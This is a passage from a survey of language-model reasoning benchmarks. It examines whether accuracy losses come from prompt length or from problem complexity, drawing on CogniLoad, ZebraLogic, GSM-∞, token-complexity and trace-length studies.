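| 7–8% | 46–53% (3 parts) | 10–12% (4 parts) |
| 28% | 66% (4 parts) | 31% (5 parts) |
| 53% | – | 56% (6 parts) |

Guaranteeing a solution raises the smallest share somewhat above 0.5%, but the matched shares stay close. Among puzzles with 40 clauses, success rises from 7% to 56% as the clauses get longer. The puzzles in the last row have twice as many parts as those in the first, so the longer prompts are much easier. Each six-part clause rules out only one assignment in 64.

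Length or the work of checking also matters among puzzles with the same share of assignments left. When that share is 28%, doubling the number of clauses lowers success from 66% to 31%. These results can't show whether the model has trouble reading 40 clauses or testing its assignments against them. The number of variables seems to matter much less. With 20 three-part clauses, the model solved 46%, 53% and 50% of puzzles with 5, 6 and 7 variables, although the number of possible assignments rises from 32 to 128.

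Length and solution share together do not fully determine how hard a puzzle is for a model. In one of the puzzle types that Es-sebbani and colleagues generated, some variables are free and each of the others must equal or oppose a free one. Two clauses enforce each link, so a formula with 20 clauses has ten linked variables, and one assignment in 1,024 is a solution regardless of the number of free variables. But the models did worse when there were more free variables, apparently because fewer variables then shared a value and the models could simplify less. The effect was significant at 20 clauses (p < 0.005) but not in a test that combined several formula sizes (p = 0.31).

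### Counting possibilities and counting conflicts

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) used two measures of difficulty on puzzles about a row of houses. The solver gets clues such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3" and must work out who lives where and what each person drinks, owns or does. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid before considering the clues, so four houses and three attributes give 24³ = 13,824 possibilities.

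The second measure is the number of conflicts that the Z3 solver encounters, averaged over 32 runs. A conflict occurs when the solver's choices so far lead to a contradiction and it must backtrack. The two measures can give different results for the same puzzle. A large grid with very direct clues is hard by the first measure because it has a huge number of possibilities, but it can be easy by the second because a solver may fill it in without any conflicts.

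The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 puzzles that models solved completely, grouped by the number of possibilities.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Accuracy also fell as conflicts increased. Lin and colleagues report that most models struggled beyond about 10 million possibilities or 20 conflicts. o1-preview's hidden reasoning trace grew by roughly 400 tokens per conflict up to 20 conflicts and leveled off beyond 30.

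These results don't show which measure is better, because the researchers didn't vary one while holding the other fixed. Both generally rise with grid size, and so does the length of the required answer, from 4 cells to 36. A cleaner test could use their puzzles to compare grids with the same number of cells. A 12-cell grid has 64 possibilities if it has two houses and six attributes, but 518,400 if it has six houses and two attributes. The answers would be almost the same length, though the clues might still differ in length.

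Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested solver conflicts more directly, using unsatisfiable formulas based on networks. Each variable is a link that is on or off, and each node requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be on. Every link touches two nodes, so a solution can exist only if the number of nodes requiring an odd count is even. Verma made that number odd. The formulas for well-connected networks and for ladder-shaped ones have almost the same ratio of clauses to variables, but at the largest size the well-connected ones caused 51 times as many conflicts on average in the Glucose solver. A third set, of random unsatisfiable formulas with a ratio of about 6, was easier still for the solver.

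| Formula | Difficulty for the solver | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected network | Hard | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | Easy | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, ratio about 6 | Very easy | 27% | 0% | 2% |

If solver conflicts predicted model accuracy, all three models should have done better on ladders than on well-connected networks. Llama 4 did much worse on ladders, and the average difference across the models was only 1.7 points. Every model had its lowest or nearly its lowest accuracy on the very easy random formulas.

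This is good evidence against a simple link between solver conflicts and these models' verdicts, but weaker evidence about how they reason. All these formulas are unsatisfiable, and the models were right less than half the time in almost every case, so a bias toward answering "satisfiable" could hide any effect of hardness. The models were also tested on smaller formulas than those with the 51-fold difference, and the solver's advantage on ladders was weaker at those sizes. The well-connected networks are hard only for a solver that works through the clauses. Anyone who notices the argument about odd and even counts can reject both kinds of formula immediately.

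Familiar wording or order can matter more than any of these measures. Verma also used formulas stating that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes with no two sharing a hole, which is impossible. Llama 3.3 correctly rejected all five in their standard form. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which changes neither the logic nor the length of the shortest proof, the model's accuracy fell to 7%.

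## Can length and complexity be varied separately in one benchmark?

A benchmark can have separate settings for length and complexity, but in existing benchmarks, changing one setting usually changes several things that could affect accuracy. The standard method is a factorial design, which tests every combination of levels of two or more factors. The smallest has four groups of problems: short and easy, short and hard, long and easy, and long and hard. If the groups are the same size, length and difficulty are uncorrelated across the test, so a linear regression that leaves out difficulty still gives the right average effect of length. The design can also show whether length reduces accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones, which would be an interaction between the two factors.

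Existing collections rarely contain enough problems to vary length and complexity separately. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, found that only 26 of the roughly 1,300 problems in the GSM8K test set take exactly eight operations. Researchers therefore write programs that generate problems for every combination of length and complexity.

### How a CogniLoad puzzle works

*CogniLoad* has the most complete factorial design of this kind. Each puzzle describes several people by attributes such as the color of their socks or the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes these attributes, and the puzzle ends with a question about one attribute of one person.

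In the paper's example, Brent starts out in green socks and purple gloves, and he last listened to classical music. According to the first statement, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music. According to the second, anyone in purple gloves who last listened to classical music puts on yellow gloves. The first statement changes Brent's music to electronic, so the second no longer applies to him and he keeps his purple gloves. A solver who ignored the order would wrongly conclude that his gloves are yellow.

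Three settings control the puzzle.

| Setting | What it controls | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, d | The number of people, attributes and values per attribute, and the most conditions and changes a statement can have | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 |
| Number of statements, N | How many statements the solver must process in order | 20, 50, 100, 250 |
| Relevant share, ρ | The percentage of statements that change the person in the question | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 |

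At d = 5, for example, there are five people with five attributes each, and each attribute has six possible values. Each statement has one to five conditions and one to five changes. The remaining statements, which change only other people, are distractors. They look just like the relevant ones, and the solver has to check their conditions to see that they don't apply.

The three settings come from cognitive load theory, which describes how learning tasks strain human working memory, though the results don't depend on the theory. It distinguishes load from the material itself, load from poor presentation, and the effort of building understanding. The researchers match the first to d, the second to the distractors, and the third to N, but they call the last match only a proxy.

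The levels give 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations. In 2025 the researchers tested 22 reasoning models, all of which now have stronger successors. They ran thirteen open-weight models on 100 puzzles per combination and the other nine, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the full DeepSeek-R1, on ten. GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 100% at N = 20 to 76% at N = 250, and from 100% at d = 1 to 82% at d = 10. Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at N = 250.

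### What the regression predicts for GPT-5

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's results. This kind of regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, so the predicted accuracy always stays between 0% and 100%. In the September 2025 version of *CogniLoad*, the formula for GPT-5 is

log-odds = 17.34 − 0.39d − 5.11 log₁₀N − 7.04ρ + 5.62ρ²

with ρ written as a fraction. When half the statements are relevant, the last two terms add up to −3.52 + 1.405 = −2.115. With d = 5 and N = 100, the log-odds are 17.34 − 1.95 − 10.22 − 2.115 = 3.055. That means odds of about 21 to 1, or an accuracy of about 95%. The table gives the same calculation for higher settings.

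| | N = 100 | N = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 5 | 95.5% | 73.5% |
| d = 10 | 75.1% | 28.3% |

Averaged over every tested d and ρ at N = 250, the formula gives 77%, close to GPT-5's score of 76%. The individual cells of the table are less certain because GPT-5 tried only ten puzzles in each.

Raising N alone lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points, raising d alone lowers it by 20, and raising both lowers it by 67. The formula has no interaction term (a product of d and N), so the extra 25 points come only from measuring accuracy in percentage points instead of log-odds.

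The conference poster for *CogniLoad* reports an interaction between length and difficulty in 17 of the 22 models. Puzzles that were both long and difficult lowered these models' accuracy more than the separate effects predicted. For those models, a single length coefficient is an average over easy and hard puzzles, and it would change if the benchmark had more of either. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction, but they were tested on a tenth as many puzzles as most of the open-weight models, so a modest interaction could have gone undetected.

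### Does task length dominate?

The abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings calls task length in *CogniLoad* "a dominant constraint", and UiT, the lead author's university, likewise reports in *What affects chatbots' ability to solve logical problems?* that length caused the models the most trouble. Whether this is true depends partly on the levels the researchers chose.

For GPT-5, length has the larger effect over the ranges tested: going from 20 to 250 statements lowers the log-odds by 5.6, while going from d = 1 to d = 10 lowers them by 3.5. If the longest puzzles had contained 100 statements, length would have lowered the log-odds by 3.6, about as much as difficulty. If the benchmark had gone up to d = 20, difficulty could have had the larger effect. The comparison depends on the ranges chosen, and there is no natural way to decide whether 250 statements are as extreme as ten people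 with ten attributes.

Even over the tested ranges, the claim doesn't hold for every model. Multiplying each published coefficient by the range of its setting gives difficulty the larger effect in 9 of the 22 models. Most of these nine are weak, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Some of them often fail on short puzzles, so their accuracy can't fall much further as the puzzles get longer. Length has the larger effect for the strongest models in the test.

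The coefficients are also hard to compare because the formula uses d itself but the logarithm of N. Doubling the number of statements always lowers GPT-5's log-odds by 1.5, about as much as adding four to d.

### What each setting changes

A larger N makes the prompt longer, but it also adds conditions to check and, if the share of relevant statements (ρ) stays fixed, more changes to the person in the question. At ρ = 50%, that person changes 25 times in a puzzle with 50 statements and 125 times in one with 250. So a drop in accuracy as N rises could come from the longer prompt or from having to track more changes.

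Some combinations in the design help separate these two explanations. The person in the question changes exactly 25 times in puzzles with 50 statements at ρ = 50%, 100 statements at ρ = 25%, and 250 statements at ρ = 10%. With d = 5, the formula predicts accuracies of 99.0%, 97.7% and 92.3% for GPT-5. Increasing the length from 50 to 250 statements therefore lowers predicted accuracy by about 7 points if the number of relevant statements stays at 25, and by about 25 points if it rises to 125.

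Most of the loss in percentage points thus seems to come from the additional changes. In log-odds, though, the first drop is 2.1 and the second 3.6, so more than half of the effect remains when the number of relevant statements is fixed. The formula also assumes that ρ has the same effect at every N, but the appendix shows that for most models the effect weakens as puzzles get longer. It would therefore be better to compare the actual accuracies in these groups.

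Changing ρ at a fixed N has the same problem in reverse, because it replaces distractors with changes that the solver has to track. This may be why accuracy often follows a U-shape, with many models doing worst when 25% to 50% of the statements are relevant. There is less to track when the relevant share is lower, and there are fewer distractors when it is higher. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, then rose to 91% as the relevant share increased. A benchmark that added distractors without removing relevant statements would probably show a simpler pattern.

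Difficulty is tied to length too. Since each statement has between one and d conditions and between one and d changes, it averages about d + 1 clauses in total. The prompt also begins by listing d attributes for each person. For d of at least 3, a puzzle therefore has about

N(d + 1) + d²

clauses. At N = 100, raising d from 5 to 10 increases this from 625 to 1,200, so the harder puzzle is nearly twice as long. Raising N from 100 to 250 at d = 5 increases it to 1,525.

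The results can also be compared using these counts. The table pairs puzzles with similar numbers of clauses but very different settings, and gives GPT-5's predicted accuracy when half the statements are relevant.

| Approximate clauses | More statements, lower d | Fewer statements, higher d |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 99.0% (N = 50, d = 5) | 99.1% (N = 20, d = 10) |
| 410 to 450 | 97.9% (N = 100, d = 3) | 97.8% (N = 50, d = 7) |
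| 625 to 650 | 95.5% (N = 100, d = 5) | 93.4% (N = 50, d = 10) |
| 1,200 to 1,525 | 73.5% (N = 250, d = 5) | 75.1% (N = 100, d = 10) |

The two columns are nearly the same, so for GPT-5 it hardly seems to matter whether the clauses come from many simple statements or fewer complicated ones. If d made the reasoning more intricate in a way that the amount of text doesn't capture, the right-hand column should be clearly lower.

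This doesn't mean that the words themselves cause the failures. Increasing d or N adds clauses, and a solver has to use nearly all of them, whereas the padding experiments added text it could safely ignore. The benchmark does hold output length fixed, because the answer is always one short sentence about one person, so longer answers can't explain the failures as they might in many of the other puzzle tests.

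### Failures from running out of tokens

The longest puzzles needed the most work but left the least room for it within the shared limit of 32,000 tokens. At d = 10 and N = 250, a prompt has about 2,850 clauses. If each takes five or six tokens, the prompt alone uses around half of the limit.

Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the limit on 268 of its 350 puzzles at N = 250, and these cases make up roughly three-quarters of all its failures in the benchmark. It also has the steepest length coefficient of the 22 models, −9.15, which the researchers connect to the overflows. The coefficient correctly describes how accuracy fell under this limit, but it is weak evidence of how well Gemini reasons over long puzzles. GPT-5 exceeded the limit on 32 of the 350 puzzles and failed about 84 in total, so even for the best model, more than a third of the failures at N = 250 were overflows.

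The same four researchers later measured this problem across the whole benchmark. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = share of attempts finished × accuracy on finished attempts

They applied this to 25 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Attempts finished | Accuracy when finished | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
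| GPT-5 | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 98% | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 92% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 100% | 58% | 58% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same overall accuracy, but they fail in different ways. R1 finished 100% of its attempts, rounded to the nearest percent, and got about a third of them wrong. Flash was usually right when it finished, but it failed to finish more than a quarter of its attempts. A larger token budget might therefore help Flash a lot, but it would do almost nothing for R1.

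Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 97% of the attempts it finished and GPT-5 on 95%, but this doesn't show that Gemini reasons better. Gemini's finished attempts are mostly on shorter puzzles, while GPT-5's include most of the longest ones. On puzzles with up to 100 statements, GPT-5 was also right about 97% of the time. Counting only finished attempts is a form of selection, like screening a problem set, and it makes models that run out of room before finishing look better than they are.

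Token limits can't explain the effect of length for most models, which made real mistakes in tracking the changes on long puzzles. Of the 22 models in the original study, 17 finished at least 96% of their attempts, and length still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave a correctly formatted but wrong answer on 2,541 of its 3,500 puzzles at N = 250. Kaiser and colleagues add that the share of unfinished attempts depends on the chosen token budget and is not a fixed property of a model.

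The paper also reports efficiency, the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens generated. Going from 20 to 250 statements reduced it by 70% to 90% for most models, more than either of the other settings did, and the paper calls length the strongest stressor of efficiency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a puzzle with 250 statements has 12.5 times as many to process as one with 20. A model that never made a mistake and used the same number of tokens per statement at both lengths would lose 92% of its efficiency. Most models lost less than that, even though their accuracy also fell, because they wrote fewer tokens per statement on the longer puzzles.

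The analysis also gives a better count of the work in each puzzle. A solver needs to follow only the person the question is about. This takes one operation for each condition in every statement, to check whether the statement applies, and one for each change in a relevant statement. With half the statements relevant, a puzzle with d = 5 and N = 100 takes about 450 operations on average. Raising N to 250 increases this to 1,125, while raising d to 10 instead increases it to 825. Both settings therefore raise the number of required operations, which a future version of the benchmark could hold fixed.

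### Filling the prompt with distractors

Another approach is to fix the total length of the prompt and fill the space the problem doesn't need with distractors. Zhou and colleagues built a generator that makes this possible for grade-school arithmetic. It starts from a graph in which each node is a quantity and the edges show how to calculate one quantity from others. If tomatoes cost 1 dollar and eggs cost twice as much, an edge leads from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. The generator picks one node as the question and measures complexity by the number of operations on the shortest route to the answer.

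To add distractors, it attaches new nodes whose values depend on the original ones but never affect them. A problem about the price of eggs might also mention that peppers cost 3 dollars more than eggs. This sentence doesn't affect the answer, but it is much harder to dismiss than a passage from Shakespeare because it concerns the same things as the rest of the problem. Retrieval software could no longer tell distractors from the sentences needed to solve the problem.

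The researchers tested 17 models on problems without distractors. As the number of operations increased, accuracy typically followed an S-shaped curve, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near zero. DeepSeek-R1's score, based on the area under this curve, was almost four times that of the best earlier models. The researchers also tested ten models on problems with distractors. With longer prompts, accuracy was lower at the same number of operations and fell more sharply as operations were added. They show separate curves for Qwen2.5-72B on problems without distractors and on prompts of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

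*CogniLoad* objects that these settings for noise and difficulty are not independent of task length. The objection holds for the problems without distractors, where each new operation needs more text, so the S-shaped curves combine the effects of length and difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that very complex problems need longer prompts, so some combinations of length and complexity are impossible. For example, no generator of this kind can fit 1,000 operations into 100 words.

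The objection is less convincing for the curves with a set prompt length. Along the 16,000-token curve, the prompts stay about the same length while the number of operations rises, so prompt length can't explain the decline. The proportion of distractors does change, because a problem with more operations has less room for them. Having fewer distractors should make the problem easier, while the extra operations make it harder. If so, the curve understates the effect of the operations. In this respect the older benchmark controls prompt length better than its critics do, since a higher d always makes a *CogniLoad* prompt longer.

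Here too, complexity depends on more than the number of operations. The generator can hide one of the basic quantities and ask for it, so the solver must work backward from a total. For example, a problem might give the total number of animals in a zoo and the number of lions, and ask for the number of monkeys. Models consistently did worse on these backward problems than on forward ones.

### Changing one algebra factor at a time

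*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated paper with the same main title, tried to separate nine factors in arithmetic and algebra problems. They include expression length, the depth of nested brackets, the number of digits, and the number of steps that depend on one another. Each test changes one factor and keeps the others at their lowest level, so the design isn't factorial and can't show whether two factors do more harm together.

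The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 8B. The best-known result comes from sums of one-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. Every model solved every sum of up to 12 products, accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30, and no model got any right at 30 or more. The researchers call each product a parallel branch, and they attribute the collapse to a limit on how many intermediate results a transformer can hold at once. They consider this limit a property of the architecture because the smallest and largest models failed at the same point.

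Expression length grew with the number of products in this test. A sum of K products has 2K digits, K multiplication signs and K − 1 plus signs, for a total of 4K − 1 symbols. Going from 12 products to 30 lengthens the expression from 47 symbols to 119 and increases the number of operations from 23 to 59. The collapse could therefore come from the longer expression, the additional operations or the number of intermediate results.

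Another of the nine tests makes it unlikely that expression length alone caused the collapse. In plain chains of additions, such as 2 + 3 + 4 + 9, the collapse across all models came only above 201 symbols, well beyond the 119 symbols of a sum with 30 products. But the chains have no multiplications, so they don't isolate the number of intermediate results.

The memory explanation also assumes that a solver must hold all 30 products at once. A solver can instead keep a running total, working out 6×7 = 42, adding 5×3 to get 57, adding 8×4 to get 89, and so on. The models could also write every product down, since the instructions asked them to solve each problem step by step. When models of such different sizes all fail at the same point, the cause could be a limit in the architecture or something in the test that they shared, such as the instructions or a cap on reply length.

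The clearest evidence against prompt length as the cause of errors comes from sums that repeat the same number, such as 7 + 7 + 7. Claude 3.5 Haiku got these right at every length tested, up to 300 terms (599 symbols). On sums of varied digits, it failed like the other models once the expressions were longer than 201 symbols. The researchers found that it had recognized the repetition and multiplied instead of adding, so the length did no harm when a shortcut made the solution short. Llama 3 8B showed the reverse, solving all the sums of 12 products but only 17% of problems with just two branches of three operations each.

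These percentages don't match the number of problems the paper reports. It describes 50 problems at every level, but 17% of 50 is 8.5 problems, and 67%, which appears several times, would be 33.5. Both figures fit a test with six problems per level, where one correct answer gives 17% and four give 67%. If the levels were that small, the general collapse is still clear, since every model went from all right to all wrong, but the exact thresholds and many of the differences between models are unclear.

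Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their nine factors are "not fully independent" and describe expression length as a stand-in for nesting and long chains of steps. They could test length more directly by having their generator add zeros. For example, 6×7 + 0 + 0 is longer than 6×7 but contains the same number of products, and the steps it adds are trivial. Combining each of several product counts with each of several zero counts would make this part of the test a factorial design.

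## Can a model's own effort or error rate measure how complex a problem is?

A model's errors and the length of its reasoning traces can show which problems are hard for that model, but neither measure separates complexity from length. Researchers use both measures because these apply to any problem with a checkable answer, while structural measures such as lookahead apply to only a few kinds of puzzle.

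### Measuring complexity by failures

The simplest measure is

complexity = 1 − average accuracy

In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) defined a question's complexity as one minus the average accuracy of all the models they evaluated. If those models solve a question in 70% of attempts, its complexity is 0.3. Choi and colleagues relied on the same idea when they adjusted their puzzle generators until Gemini 3 Flash solved a chosen share of the puzzles.

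A complexity score based on models' error rate is useful for sorting questions into easy and hard ones, but it can't explain why models fail. A score of 0.9 means only that models fail the question 90% of the time, so it is circular to say they fail because the question is complex.

The score also includes any effect of length. Suppose models solve a puzzle in 80% of attempts, but in only 65% after someone pads it with irrelevant text. Its complexity score rises from 0.20 to 0.35, although the underlying puzzle is the same. If a regression on failure rate used this score to control for complexity, the length coefficient would be zero however much harm length does, because the score is the failure rate and so predicts it perfectly.

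A researcher could measure complexity with one group of models and study the failures of another. This removes the strict circularity, but if long prompts hurt both groups, the complexity score still partly reflects length. Item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from a table of right and wrong answers, has the same weakness.

One way to check such scores is to compare them with how much models write. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens per question grew roughly exponentially with the difficulty estimated from models' answers. The paper presents this as evidence that its difficulty scale is more than a statistical fit. But the token count includes the prompt, and a longer prompt may also lower accuracy. Zhang, Tian and Zhang counted the lines of reasoning in successful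 answers and found a much weaker relationship. The number of lines increased with complexity, but the strength of the trend was only 0.102, where 0 means no trend and 1 a perfect one.

### Does the best trace length follow complexity?

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that an ideal model would write reasoning tokens in proportion to a question's complexity. If real models did this, their token counts would be a good measure of complexity.

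Lee and colleagues describe tasks as machines that move from state to state, and they tested how trace length relates to the number of transitions and states. In one of their ten tasks, the model follows a pointer around a circular list. In another, it tracks which position each soccer player has after a series of swaps.

The models received no instructions about length. When their responses were grouped by length, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Across 11 models, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of transitions but only 0.23 with the number of states. Trace length therefore seems to reflect how many steps a problem takes much better than how many different situations the solver has to distinguish.

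Individual models varied widely around these averages, though. The correlation with transitions ranged from 0.60 to 0.96, while the correlation with states ranged from −0.88 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B. Without the −0.88, the average for states would be 0.34.

Prompt length may explain part of the contrast. In the pointer task, each transition adds a line such as "pointer = pointer + 9" to the prompt, while lengthening the circular list only changes a number. One of the other tasks, predicting the result of a short Python program, could avoid this problem, because making a loop run 50 times instead of 5 multiplies the steps by ten but adds only one digit to the prompt.

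The best length also isn't necessarily the length a model should aim for. Nobody assigned the lengths, and a model that makes a mistake may backtrack and write more, so long traces can be less accurate even if the extra text caused no errors.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved how many reasoning tokens some problems need at minimum. They used a simplified model of a transformer in which, if the text is split in two at any point, only a fixed amount of information about the first part can reach the second part while the model produces one token.

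In this simplified model, parity needs no reasoning trace, because the solver only has to pass on whether the count of ones so far is even or odd. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is harder, because the lead of one digit over the other can be as large as the string is long, and a fixed amount of information can't always carry it. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the trace for this problem must grow at least in proportion to the string's length. The two problems therefore need traces of very different lengths, even when their prompts are equally long and a solver that reads one digit at a time takes the same number of steps on both.

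The proof concerns the shortest possible trace, which may be shorter than the one a model writes. GPT-5.2's traces grew roughly in proportion to the input on this task and two other hard ones, but the reasoning models tested often used substantially more tokens than the minimum. A problem that is easy in the simplified model can also be hard in practice, as LaMDA's failures on parity showed.

Trace length can still contain information that prompt length doesn't. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with the time people took to answer the same questions. People took longer on longer questions (a correlation of 0.669), so the researchers first removed the part of both measures that prompt length could predict. For gpt-oss-120b, the correlation between token counts and human times remained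 highly significant. Some questions apparently took both people and the model longer for reasons other than the amount of text.

### When traces stop growing

A good measure of complexity should keep rising as problems get harder, but reasoning traces sometimes get shorter. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested four reasoning models on the Tents puzzle, in which the player must place one tent next to each tree on a grid. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and each row and column must contain a given number of tents. A known method solves the puzzles used in the paper in time proportional to the size of the grid.

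The number of tokens that DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini used grew roughly in proportion to the number of squares in the puzzles they solved. R1 consistently used more tokens than o3-mini on puzzles of the same size. No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 squares.

With failed attempts included, o3-mini's token count peaked at about 100 squares and then fell. If token count measured complexity, the larger puzzles, which o3-mini never solved, would be simpler than the ones at the peak. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest that the decline may be a "frustration" effect, but they didn't see the same decline in the other models. Counting only solved puzzles avoids the decline, but it provides no measurement for puzzles that are too hard for the model to solve.

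The Tents results also show that trace length depends on the model's settings. When o3-mini ran at a higher reasoning effort, its token count rose more steeply with puzzle size, and it used more tokens even on small puzzles that it could solve at lower effort. Similarly, in the padding experiments, irrelevant text shortened reasoning models' traces without making the problems simpler.

Training can also remove the link between trace length and difficulty. *m2sv* (2026) asks models to match street photographs to maps, and sorts the questions by how long people take to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on the questions that took people longer. Small Qwen models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task became more accurate, but their traces were nearly constant in length. Judged by trace length alone, all the questions would seem about equally complex for these models.

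Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a model from scratch to find out what determines the length of its traces. They generated 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares and solved each with A*, a standard search method that first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route. The training examples included every step of the search, so the researchers knew exactly how long a correct trace should be. The model had about 380 million parameters, far fewer than the reasoning models in other tests.

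The model found a valid path in 80% of new mazes from the same generator, and its traces were longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes from a generator with a different style, trace length was no longer related to the number of A* steps. On grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit without a solution.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. The contrast between the two kinds of maze supports this, but they sometimes judge the relationship too strictly. They argue that if there were a correlation, the model's traces would be about as long as the A* traces. But traces that were always twice as long as the A* traces would still correlate perfectly with them. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to large reasoning models,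 because this model only learned to imitate one search method and never received a reward for a correct answer.

### The fewest tokens that are enough

Models often write far more than they need, so another approach is to look for the smallest number of tokens that is enough. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, call this the token complexity of a question. They propose that each question has a threshold τ for a given model, such that

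the answer is correct if the response has at least τ tokens, and wrong otherwise

To find the thresholds, they gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same mathematics questions with 31 instructions, such as "Be concise", "Only use bullet points" and limits on the number of words. On one question from MATH-500, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, for 29 of the 31 instructions.

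Across the models and three sets of questions, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of the responses as right or wrong. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the same responses they then classified, which makes this accuracy less impressive. A very low threshold classifies every response correctly if the model solves the question under every instruction, and an infinite threshold does so if the model never solves it. The highest figures came from GSM8K, which has many questions that these models solve under every instruction.

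On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer, 79% with ungrammatical reasoning (an average of 189 tokens per response), and 81% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (586 tokens). It needed some reasoning, but using about two-thirds less text lowered its score by only two points. The form of the reasoning also matters for some models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70% with 194 tokens in bullet points but only 63% with 304 tokens in numbers and equations.

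Token complexity and ordinary trace length can give very different results. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally wrote 200 tokens per question, while its average token complexity was 18. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's response lengths and the questions' token complexity ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, depending on the instruction.

Token complexity also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was almost as accurate as Sonnet on GSM8K, but its average token complexity was 42. Questions that a model never solves have infinite token complexity, so the measure can't rank the hardest ones. Because the thresholds come from a model's failures, padding that made the model need more reasoning would raise a question's token complexity without changing the underlying problem.

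### Combining accuracy and effort

Wu and colleagues combine accuracy and tokens in a measure they call LLM Complexity. The model first writes a trace of 16,000 tokens, and if it stops early, a further prompt asks it to check its reasoning and continue. The researchers then cut the trace at various points from 1,000 tokens upward and ask the model to answer from what it has written so far. This gives a curve of accuracy against the token budget, which here covers only the trace. The measure is

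LLM Complexity = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve) / (width of the budget range)

with the budget on a logarithmic scale. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a task that needs more tokens gets a higher score. The table shows two invented tasks, with only three budgets for simplicity.

| Token budget | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 60% |
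| 16,000 | 90% | 60% |

Each budget is four times the one before, so both intervals are equally wide on the logarithmic scale. For task A, the average accuracy is (20% + 60%) / 2 = 40% in the first interval and (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% in the second. The overall average is 57.5%, which gives a complexity of 1 − 0.575 = 0.425. The logarithmic scale keeps the large budgets from dominating the average. On an ordinary scale, the second interval would be four times as wide as the first, and the complexity would fall to 0.32.

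Task B has a complexity of 0.40, so it counts as slightly simpler than task A. But with 16,000 tokens, the model solves 90% of the problems in task A and only 60% of those in task B. The score combines how many tokens a model needs with how often it fails regardless of its token limit.

As Task B shows, LLM Complexity equals the error rate when accuracy is the same at every budget. In general, it is the error rate averaged over the budgets. It therefore can't explain the failures it is computed from, and it rises whenever a long prompt lowers accuracy.

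### Is the combined score better than trace length?

Wu and colleagues tested LLM Complexity with their five models and 12 algorithmic tasks, using lists of 10 to 100 items and 32 problems of each size. If it measures a property of the tasks themselves, it should rank them similarly across models and prompts. The table compares its average rank correlations with those of plain trace length, measured before any prompt to continue.

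| Comparison | Trace length | LLM Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Between models, 12 algorithmic tasks | 0.836 | 0.834 |
| Between prompts, all six versions | 0.875 | 0.913 |
| Prompt that forbids reasoning, against the others | 0.762 | 0.928 |
| Prompt that asks for one list item per line, against the others | 0.892 | 0.811 |
| Between models, nine tasks with real-world rules | 0.697 | 0.941 |

On the algorithmic tasks, the models agreed equally well under both scores, so the more elaborate one had no clear advantage. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was slightly higher for LLM Complexity (0.664 versus 0.650).

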